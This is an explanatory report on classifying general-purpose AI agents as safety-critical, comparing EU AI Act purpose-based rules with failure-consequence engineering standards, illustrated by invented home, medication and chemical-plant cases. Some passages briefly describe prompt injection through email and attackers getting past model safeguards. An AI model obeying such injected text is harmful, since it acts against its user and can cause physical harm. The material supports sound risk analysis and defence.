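# When a general-purpose AI agent counts as safety-critical: classification by intended function and by consequence of failure

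## What makes a system safety-critical, and why general-purpose agents are hard to place

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals and hospital infusion pumps. Engineers and regulators separate such systems from ordinary ones because the label brings more testing, more documentation and often an external inspection. Most machines are fairly easy to classify because each does one job that everyone knows.

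A general-purpose agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools on many kinds of task, rather than on a single task fixed by its maker. The same agent can answer a letter and switch on an oven. Two common ways to decide whether such a product is safety-critical are to look at what its maker says it is for and to look at what happens if it fails. These methods can lead to opposite classifications of the same product.

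### Hazard, severity and risk

The vocabulary comes from product safety and is older than modern AI. The usual definitions are in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a gas valve left open with no flame. Severity is how bad the harm would be. A burnt fingertip is minor, while a gas explosion in an occupied flat is among the most severe household accidents. Grading scales vary. EU guidelines cited by OPSS, the UK product safety regulator, grade severity partly by whether the injured person can recover.

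Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break that probability into the exposure of people to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The open valve harms someone only if a person is in the building, something lights the gas, and nobody notices the leak in time. Gas suppliers add a smell so that people are more likely to notice a leak, which lowers the risk without changing the hazard or its severity.

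The risks a system poses and the controls it needs depend on where it is and who is near it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. ISO/IEC use the term "vulnerable consumer" for someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information, and expect designers to plan for such people.

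### What a safety class obliges a maker to do

The ISO/IEC procedure applies to any product. The maker identifies the likely users, then the intended use and any misuse that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. The maker then lists the hazards from installation through to disposal and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the maker first changes the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then adds guards and protective devices, and only then relies on instructions and warnings, because people might not follow them.

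Systems in a higher safety class need stronger evidence that they are safe. McDermid and colleagues write that, in general, as the consequences of failure get worse, developers must verify their software more rigorously and in more depth, and the people who check the work must be more independent of those who did it. The US Department of Defense's military standard *System Safety* (2012) has a table that links an index of software criticality to "level of rigor" tasks. Engineers typically use two methods of analysis. In fault tree analysis, they start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate, and work down to the faults that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from a part that can fail and work up to the effect on the whole system. Both methods help to find any single fault that could cause the hazard on its own, so that designers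 can remove it or add a backup. In many sectors the results go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting.

Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties of any that may still be sold, but they do not always need an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how AI in regulated products, such as lifts or gas appliances, enters this class. One condition is that the product's own law must already require a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent body. The AI classification therefore builds on an existing requirement for an assessor. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains that a manufacturer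 can still rely on harmonised standards instead where the product law offers that choice.

The high-risk duties have not started. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that makers were supposed to follow, the one on quality management. A company that classifies its product in December 2026 is therefore preparing for duties that do not yet bind it.

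A product's safety class affects liability less directly. It affects what each side can show after an accident, but does not determine who pays. A maker with a duty to analyse failures leaves a record, which an injured person's lawyer can compare with what the class required. If the maker put the product in the lowest class, there may be no such record, and the dispute is more likely to depend on what the maker should have foreseen.

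### How a tool call turns a sentence into an action

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes agents as AI models that use tools such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface to pursue goals, often ones a user states in plain language. It uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Tool access means the software functions, accounts and devices that the agent can read from or act on.

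Suppose a user types "warm the oven for six o'clock". The scaffolding passes the model this sentence and a list of available tools with the settings each one accepts. The model writes back a structured line with the name of the oven tool, a temperature and a time. This output is only text, which the scaffolding reads and turns into a command to the oven. At the set time, the heating element comes on. The oven's reply goes back to the model as more text, and the model either takes another step or tells the user it has finished.

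The same thing happens with purely digital tools. An agent with access to a calendar can change or delete an entry, which may matter a great deal if the entry is a reminder to take medicine.

A chatbot that misreads a request gives a wrong answer the user can ignore, but an agent may act on the mistake, for example by heating an oven in an empty house. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "action amplification", meaning that a small error in reasoning or in reading an instruction becomes a change in the outside world, such as altered data, new permissions or an irreversible process. The paper is a perspective article that explains how such accidents can happen but does not estimate how often they do.

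They also discuss prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an agent reads that makes the agent act against its user's wishes. This works because many AI systems do not reliably tell instructions apart from data. For example, an agent may obey a sentence in an email that it should treat only as data.

### Two rules that can disagree

An assessor can set a system's safety class by the purpose its maker states (function-based classification) or by the harm its failure could cause (consequence-based classification).

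For a lot of conventional equipment, the choice of rule makes no difference. A car's brakes are safety-critical under both rules because they are there to prevent collisions and their failure may well cause one. The rules give different results when a system has a harmless purpose but can fail dangerously. The European Commission's example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, so it is not safety-critical under the function rule. But if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the system is safety-critical under the consequence rule.

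The Commission contrasts this with an AI system that is also meant to save energy, but does so by learning a household's habits and adjusting the heating schedule. If the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill, neither rule makes the system safety-critical. The two products could have nearly the same description, and telling them apart would take an engineer who knows how each can fail. The Commission published this draft in May 2026, before the July amendment to the AI Act, so the example is better as an illustration of the two rules than as a statement of current law.

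The rules also differ in how much control the provider, the company that places the system on the market, has over the classification. The Commission notes that the provider has a high degree of control under a test of intent, because the evidence is its own instructions, technical documents and advertising. The provider has less control under a test of consequences, where the evidence is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail.

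Agents are hard to classify by either test. The stated purpose of a general-purpose agent is usually something like helping with everyday tasks. According to the EU's July regulation, a system meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not have a safety function. Most agents on sale would fit that description, whatever their owners connect them to. The function test is therefore quick to apply, but it gives nearly the same answer for every agent.

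Applying the consequence rule requires a list of what could go wrong, and for an agent that list has no obvious end. McDermid and colleagues describe a much milder version of the problem with an electric motor for vehicles. A customer might fit one motor to each wheel, a single motor to the rear axle, or use some other arrangement. The motor was harder to analyse than one actual design because the engineers had to consider every possible use. An agent is harder still because, unlike the motor, it can gain new abilities whenever its owner links another account or device.

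### Three cases

Three invented cases show how the rules work in practice. Their settings are plausible. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents were increasingly common across industries, with uses including customer service and robot control. They also found that existing techniques could reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

**Case A is a home assistant.** It reads the household's email and calendar, and it controls the front-door lock, the heating and an oven. The maker sells it as a way to save time, and its instructions do not mention safety. It could unlock the door for the wrong person, turn off the heating during a freeze, or leave the oven on with nobody home. Because it reads email, anyone who knows the family's email address can send it text. The Commission's draft discusses AI in household devices such as thermostats, washing machines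 and refrigerators. It treats most of these as outside the safety category but lists smart door locks as a possible exception.

**Case B is a medication reminder.** A general-purpose assistant keeps the medicine schedule of an older user who lives alone and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. The assistant gives reminders, records the doses the user reports, and answers questions such as "have I taken today's tablet?" Its control authority, meaning how directly its output causes a physical effect, is low because it supplies information and a person acts on it. The possible harm is still serious, because missed doses raise the chance of a dangerous clot and extra doses raise the chance of serious bleeding. If the assistant loses an entry and answers "no", the user may take a second tablet. Evidence of present use is thinner than for the other two cases. Bengio and colleagues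 report that general-purpose AI is already used in healthcare, which is a much broader claim.

**Case C is an agent on an industrial dashboard** at a chemical plant. It reads the alarms and summarises them for control-room staff. At release, it can read plant data but cannot change anything. Some months later, the plant's owner gives it permission to change set points, the target values for temperature, pressure and similar variables that the automatic controllers try to hold. The owner is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. The provider still describes the agent as a tool for summarising alarms.

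The first stage of Case C is close to current practice. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele et al., 2026), a review of 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, found that AI is widely used in critical infrastructure for jobs such as fault detection and predictive maintenance. That finding covers AI of all kinds, so it is weaker evidence for the second stage, where a general-purpose agent changes the settings itself. But the review predicts that growing use of general-purpose AI in these systems will create risks that current assurance methods can't handle.

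The change of permissions in Case C may also get less scrutiny than it needs, because it came after the plant's engineers first approved the agent. When they approved it, the worst it could do was write a misleading summary. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering examines the decision to deploy a system more closely than later updates.

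## Classifying by intended function, and what happens when the purpose is general

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by function for a list of sensitive uses, and US law similarly classifies medical devices by their "intended use." A general-purpose agent's class depends on how regulators interpret a very broad statement of purpose.

### From a stated purpose to a set of duties

Classification starts with the provider's description of the product. Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Both manuals and adverts count as evidence of that use. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission tells providers to describe what the system can do and to leave no ambiguity about its scope.

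The provider then checks whether that purpose matches a use listed in Annex III of the Act. If it does, the system is high-risk under Article 6(2). The law firm Arthur Cox lists eight areas in the Annex: employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, biometrics, policing, border control and migration, and the courts and democratic processes. Each area covers only specific uses. Employment, for example, includes software that filters job applications but not software that books meeting rooms. AI in regulated products such as lifts is classified separately under Article 6(1), where the harm a failure could cause also counts.

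Some systems in a listed area still fall outside the class. According to ADVANT Nctm, another law firm, Article 6(3) lets a provider exclude a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, such as one that only classifies documents or reorganises information. A provider cannot exclude a system that profiles people. A general-purpose agent could sort applications in one task and recommend a candidate in the next, so its provider would struggle to use this exclusion without restricting what the agent does.

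If a system's stated purpose matches a high-risk use under the AI Act, its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, document the design and make human oversight possible. The stated purpose also affects how demanding these duties are. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), which analysed a draft of the Act, notes that a system for immigration decisions may need to be more accurate than one that recognises songs.

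Providers make this assessment themselves, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that these authorities can impose penalties for misclassifying a high-risk system.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that a provider could predict from the way people behave. Only the intended purpose counts towards classification under Article 6(2). Foreseeable misuse is considered later, under Article 9, when the provider of a system that is already high-risk assesses its risks. A dangerous misuse that everyone can predict therefore does not make a system high-risk by itself.

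In Case B, the medication reminder, the classification depends on how the maker presents the product. If the maker's adverts show the assistant reminding someone to take tablets, medication reminders are part of its intended purpose. If the instructions clearly say not to use it for medicines and an older user does so anyway, that is foreseeable misuse. The assistant sends the same reminders in both situations, and a lost entry could lead to the same double dose. Many real products probably fall in between, because their makers advertise help with daily life and never mention medicines.

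### Why a general purpose strains the rule

Boine and Rolnick trace the rule to EU product safety law, under which the same material can face different requirements depending on its use. Their example is geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. This works because the manufacturer knows both uses in advance and can prepare the fabric for each.

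The provider of a general-purpose system often cannot do this. Some duties apply from the design stage, when the provider may not know whether anyone will use the system for a high-risk task. The requirements also depend on the task, including which people it affects, because the training data has to suit them. Boine and Rolnick conclude that there are too many possible uses for a provider to comply in advance, even if it wanted to. They add that the problem already existed when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, ten months after the release of GPT-3, a language model with no particular intended purpose.

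Their paper also records how lawmakers tried to deal with it. In November 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, proposed that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and so should not trigger the Act's duties. Anyone who used one for a high-risk task would become its provider. In May 2022 the Council reversed its position and proposed that providers of systems that people might use in high-risk settings should have most of the high-risk duties, unless their instructions explicitly excluded such uses. Boine and Rolnick thought providers could have just written the exclusion into their terms of use. In November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council settled on a text that left the details to later legislation.

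The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. An agent usually comes under both sets of rules because it is a system with a model inside it. But the rules for models do not determine what the agent is for.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

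Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers systems that their providers present as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions. If the provider's materials do not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

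A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote the excluded uses. For instance, a company could not rule out recruitment in its terms while its website shows the agent ranking job applicants. The Commission wants limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. That would close much of the loophole in the Council's text of May 2022, although a provider could still stay out of the class by excluding every listed use and not advertising any of them.

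Paragraph 12 would also shift the boundary between intended purpose and misuse. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything, the Commission would count a foreseeable use as intended, even if the provider never mentioned that use and might argue that it is misuse. The agent's capabilities would then affect the result of a test that formally depends on what the provider states.

The result for the home assistant in Case A is odd. Its maker sells it as a way to save time and states no limits, so paragraph 12 could well make it high-risk because it could also filter job applications or assess someone's credit, which are both listed uses. Unlocking the front door of a private house is not a listed use. If the maker excluded every listed use in all its materials, the assistant would no longer be high-risk under Annex III, but it would still control the lock, the heating and the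 oven.

### Status of the guidelines in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted final guidelines, so it is not yet known whether they will keep paragraph 12. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the 2 February deadline given in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The consultation ran until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act.

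On 30 July, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described these guidelines as a draft, although the Commission had adopted final guidelines on transparency ten days earlier. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covered the work of the Act's governing bodies in November without reporting that the guidelines had been adopted. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, writes that the Commission has promised the final text by the end of 2026.

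Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them would need to record its reasons.

### Who becomes the provider when the purpose changes

A system's purpose can change after it is on the market, and Article 25 determines who is then responsible. As the European Commission explains, distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties can take on a provider's duties in three situations:

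- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, a firm that bought an office assistant and set it up to filter job applications would become the provider of a high-risk system.

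The July amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left these situations unchanged but rewrote the original provider's duties. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine companies that fail to cooperate. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

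An exclusion clause could therefore help a provider keep the agent out of the high-risk class under paragraph 12, and it also removes the provider's duty under Article 25 to assist whoever repurposes the agent. The recruiting firm would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to that assistance. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools to agree in writing on information and technical access, but it is unclear how much that would help a firm whose supplier has already ruled out the use. Boine and Rolnick doubted in 2023 that schools, emergency services and other local public bodies would have the resources to make a general-purpose system compliant, partly because these bodies would need access to its training data.

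As amended, the European Union's Act also exempts most high-risk systems sold before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent can gain a new tool through a setting in its owner's account, and it is debatable whether that counts as a significant design change.

### A private person connects an agent to a lock

Suppose someone links a general-purpose agent to the lock on their own front door, and the agent's maker has never mentioned locks. Article 25 probably does not make anyone the provider of a high-risk system in this case.

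The owner is not legally a deployer. The draft that Boine and Rolnick analysed excluded people who use AI in "a personal non-professional activity", and the final Act has the same exception. Article 25 also covers "other third parties", which might in theory include a private person. But that person would have to change the system's intended purpose, which is defined by the provider's documents. Linking a lock changes what the agent can do but not those documents. The new use would also have to be high-risk under Article 6, and Annex III does not list home door locks.

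The agent's maker therefore remains the provider of a system that is not high-risk, and the owner has no deployer's duties under the Act. The lock's maker is responsible for the lock as it left the factory. The danger comes from combining the two, which lets an agent that reads email from strangers open the door. Article 25 does not require anyone to assess this combination.

A landlord who connected the same agent to the locks of 200 flats would be a deployer, because this is a professional activity. Article 25 would still have no effect unless the use became high-risk, regardless of the number of doors. In Case C, the plant's owner is also a deployer, and permission to change set points looks much more like a new purpose than permission to read alarms. Whether the use is high-risk depends on whether a chemical plant fits the Act's entry on critical infrastructure or one of its product rules.

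### The Commission's view of agents, and its critics

The Act has no separate category for agents. On an undated page of the same help site, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover agents. An agent that qualifies as high-risk will be subject to the same requirements as any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and leaves open whether it will develop further measures.

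The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission assesses whether the model poses systemic risk under the Act, a status that brings extra duties for the model's provider. Annex III has no comparable criterion for the finished agent, so connecting an agent to a door lock does not count toward its classification under that annex.

Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. They mainly criticise the duties that follow classification. The Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, with no single correct answer. The Act's list of attacks that system providers must guard against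 includes data poisoning (the corruption of training data) but not prompt injection. The oversight rules presuppose that a person can stop the system and leave it in a safe state, but stopping an agent that has already unlocked a door leaves the door unlocked.

If they are right, putting more agents in the high-risk class would not be enough to make those agents safe. They want technical standards that explain how the duties on oversight, data and accuracy apply to agents, ideally before those duties take effect. Official work on this is at an early stage. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026 and discussed agents as one possible topic for its future advice.

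### The case for classifying by function

A company knows what it wants its product to do, so under a function-based rule it can look up its duties before it pays for the design. A consequence-based rule offers less certainty at that stage.

General-purpose agents get less of this benefit. Under paragraph 12, a provider would have to judge whether its overall presentation of the agent promotes a listed use, and which uses are foreseeable. Careful lawyers could disagree about both. The provider could regain some certainty by making narrower claims about the agent, which may be what the Commission hopes for.

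The rule is also cheap to apply, which matters to small companies and to authorities that oversee thousands of products. An assessor mostly needs the provider's documents and the list. But the assessor saves money by skipping the analysis that would have found the problem with the lock. Boine and Rolnick worry about self-assessment because developers of similar systems disagree about the risks, and those who report fewer can get to market sooner. They were writing about a proposed register of AI models, but the same incentive exists wherever companies assess their own products.

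The rule also assigns responsibility. A regulator can question whoever wrote the instructions and adverts, and Article 25 passes the duties to a business that gives the system a high-risk purpose. This works reasonably well between companies but not in a household, where the person who makes the dangerous connection has no duties and the company that made it possible may never learn of it.

### The case against

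The most obvious objection is that the maker states the intended function, so a company that wants a lower class can understate its product's purpose. Defenders of the rule can answer that authorities look at all of the company's materials, and that paragraph 12 would let them disregard a disclaimer that the adverts contradict. If the Commission keeps the paragraph, that is a good answer to misleading descriptions, but it does not address a maker that sincerely excludes every listed use, advertises truthfully, and still sells an agent that opens doors.

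A deeper problem is that the label does not limit what the agent can do. Software permissions determine whether a command reaches the lock, and a sentence in a brochure will not stop a mistaken tool call or a prompt injection. Most products can also be used in ways their labels don't describe. A knife maker does not answer for everything people do with knives, and a rule that counted every possible use would go too far, since it would put ordinary laptops in the highest class. But an agent, unlike a knife, can gain new abilities after its sale, and lawmakers can choose a standard between the stated purpose and every conceivable use.

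The European Union did so in the July amendment, for a different kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if their design or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under a similar rule for physical harm, the maker of the home assistant would have to show what prevents the agent from opening the door to a stranger, regardless of the purpose it advertised.

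## Engineering standards that classify by consequence of failure

Engineers classified equipment by the harm its failure could cause long before AI agents existed. Three widely used standards do this in different ways. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, ISO 26262 covers electronics in road vehicles, and MIL-STD-882E is the US military standard with the table of "level of rigor" tasks. IEC 62304 is a similar standard for medical device software.

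### IEC 61508: a failure target for each safety function

IEC 61508 applies when an electronic system carries out a safety function, meaning a function whose purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk. An example is the system that shuts down a chemical reactor when its pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of acceptable failure rates. For a function that rarely has to act, like the reactor shutdown, the rate is the probability of a dangerous failure each time it is needed. For a function that acts often or continuously, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour. The 2010 edition has these ranges:

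| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers cannot set a failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system. These limits are the lowest currently achievable for relatively complex systems, according to a draft of the next edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025).

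Engineers consider the consequence of failure when they choose the level. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the SIL 3 range. A worse explosion would justify a lower tolerable frequency and so a higher level. IEC leaves each industry to set the tolerable frequency and provides only a framework and some example methods.

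This calculation classifies the shutdown system, but not whatever made the pressure rise. In Case C, suppose the agent gains permission to change set points and its mistakes raise the pressure dangerously once a year. The shutdown system must now fail on no more than one demand in 20,000, which requires SIL 4. The agent has made the plant harder to protect, but it has no SIL because nobody gave it a safety function.

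### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Its classes, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D the most demanding. QM (quality management) ranks below A and means that a carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has published a detailed example, which analyses a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane.

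Analysts rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard could cause harm.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. C3 means that this is difficult or impossible.

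They then look up the class:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three numbers gives every rating in the table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step on any scale therefore has the same effect as one step on any other.

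One hazard in NHTSA's analysis is that the system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane. The scenario is a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway with an inattentive driver. The car would probably hit a solid object beside the road, which could kill someone, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, so exposure is E4. The driver could not take over in time, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which puts the hazard in class D.

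NHTSA puts the same hazard in class B if the design ensures that the driver stays engaged. An attentive driver can correct the steering, so controllability is rated C1, which combined with S3 and E4 gives class B. The crash would be just as severe in both cases. Under ISO 26262, a hazard that could kill people can still have a low class if it rarely arises or is easy to control.

Foreseeable misuse also affects the class in this analysis, unlike under Article 6(2) of the AI Act. NHTSA's analysts had seen reports of drivers who stopped watching the road despite warnings in the owner's manual. They also cited research in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert, and other studies in which drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. They therefore rated systems that allow such misuse separately, and gave all five hazards they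 had identified a D rating in those systems. A design that kept the driver engaged lowered the class for four of the five hazards, while a warning in the manual had no effect on it.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. NHTSA therefore left out cases where working sensors misjudge the lane, for example in poor light. An agent that misreads an email usually has no broken part either, so many of its most likely mistakes would fall outside the standard. McDermid and colleagues describe a newer branch of safety engineering, "safety of the intended function", that examines whether a system is safe when it operates as intended. They think the car industry had perhaps overlooked this question.

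### MIL-STD-882E: severity and control

The military standard sorts accidents into four categories of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million, with a similar threshold for environmental damage. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents could make someone miss a day or more of work, and negligible ones could cause only lesser injuries. The Department of Defense calls something safety-critical if its failure could have catastrophic or critical results.

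For most equipment, analysts combine severity with the probability of an accident. For software, they combine it with a software control category, which measures how directly the software controls hazardous equipment and what else could prevent an accident. Each combination has a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
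|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment, with no assured way to detect and stop an error in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with independent backups in both cases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
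| 4. Influential: supplies safety-related information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 4, they do safety-specific testing. At index 3, the testing must be in depth, and they also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. If the developers skip the work for index 1, the program manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the high risk.

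### The same model as adviser and as actuator

Case C shows why control needs a scale separate from severity. A chemical release could kill people, so the agent belongs in the catastrophic column throughout. At first it only summarises alarms, and the control room keeps its usual alarm display. The staff don't need the summary to prevent an accident, so the agent is in category 4 and its index is 3. Months later, the owner lets it change set points. If nothing independent can catch a bad set point in time, the agent is now in category 1 and its index is 1.

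The model and the worst possible accident at the plant are the same before and after the change, so a scale based only on severity would put both versions in the same class. The table puts them in different classes because a trained person with another source of information can catch a misleading summary, while a bad set point goes straight to the automatic controllers.

An agent that only gives advice does not always get a lower class. Suppose the plant removes the old alarm display and the staff rely on the agent's summary to know when to act. The agent now meets the display criterion in category 2, because omitting an alarm could lead directly to an accident. Its index is 1, the same as if it controlled the set points, although its software and permissions have not changed.

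Some assessors might also disagree with category 4 for the original version. The Department of Defense defines "safety-related" as involving marginal or negligible harm, so an assessor who reads the definition strictly could choose category 3 and index 2 for information about a possible chemical release.

Developers might be unable to complete the work required for index 1, however much effort they put in. They can analyse the code of the scaffolding that connects the model to the plant, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect full visibility and understanding of such models, even simple ones. If the work can't be completed, the manager would have to seek acceptance of a high risk or take away the agent's control of the set points.

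### Why software often has no failure probability

Hardware wears out, and nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick or a resistor will burn out, but engineers can estimate a failure rate by counting failures across thousands of similar parts. Software faults are systematic, which means they come from mistakes in the specification, design or code. Every copy has the same fault from the first day, so replacing one copy with another does not help. The fault causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

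The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and does not accept historical data as a basis for it. Most software is specific to its application, so a good record in one place is weak evidence about another. The department's standard uses the software's degree of control instead. The IEC also accepts that engineers cannot generally quantify systematic failures, but it keeps numerical targets in its standard. Developers who meet all of that standard's requirements may claim that the safety function meets its target, although nobody has measured the failure rate.

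Very low failure rates are also difficult to establish by testing. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 4, testers would therefore need about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure. SIL 1 needs only 300,000 hours, which 1,000 copies could complete in under two weeks. Both figures assume that test conditions match actual use.

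A language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt, so a tester can run a task many times and count the failures. The resulting failure rate applies only to those tasks and that version of the model. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes in what an agent reads can lead to surprisingly different responses. An attacker who uses prompt injection can look for the wording that works and send it every time. The owner would then learn little about the risk from the tested failure rate.

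Measured failure rates have also been far above the usual targets. McDermid and colleagues compared conventional safety targets of about one unsafe failure per million operations or hours with tests in which attackers got past a model's safeguards tens of percent of the time. They added that the acceptable rate depends on what the model is used for.

### Editions in force in December 2026

All three standards are under revision or review. Voting on the third edition of the first part of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 entry, which still lists the edition as in development. The 2010 edition therefore remains in force.

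The new edition will clarify how the standard applies to AI. Its 2025 draft uses three classes from a technical report on AI and functional safety. Class I is AI that developers can build and check with existing safety standards, class II is AI that needs additional methods, and class III is AI for which no adequate set of methods is known. The draft covers class I, and also class II if developers follow a separate AI specification. For class III, IEC mentions only that SILs can apply to the hardware running the software. A large language model would probably be in class III, so the standard would provide no way for the model itself to achieve a SIL.

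The part of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*) that contains the ratings was last published in 2018, and ISO has marked it for revision. A 12-week ballot began on 14 October 2026 on a draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management.

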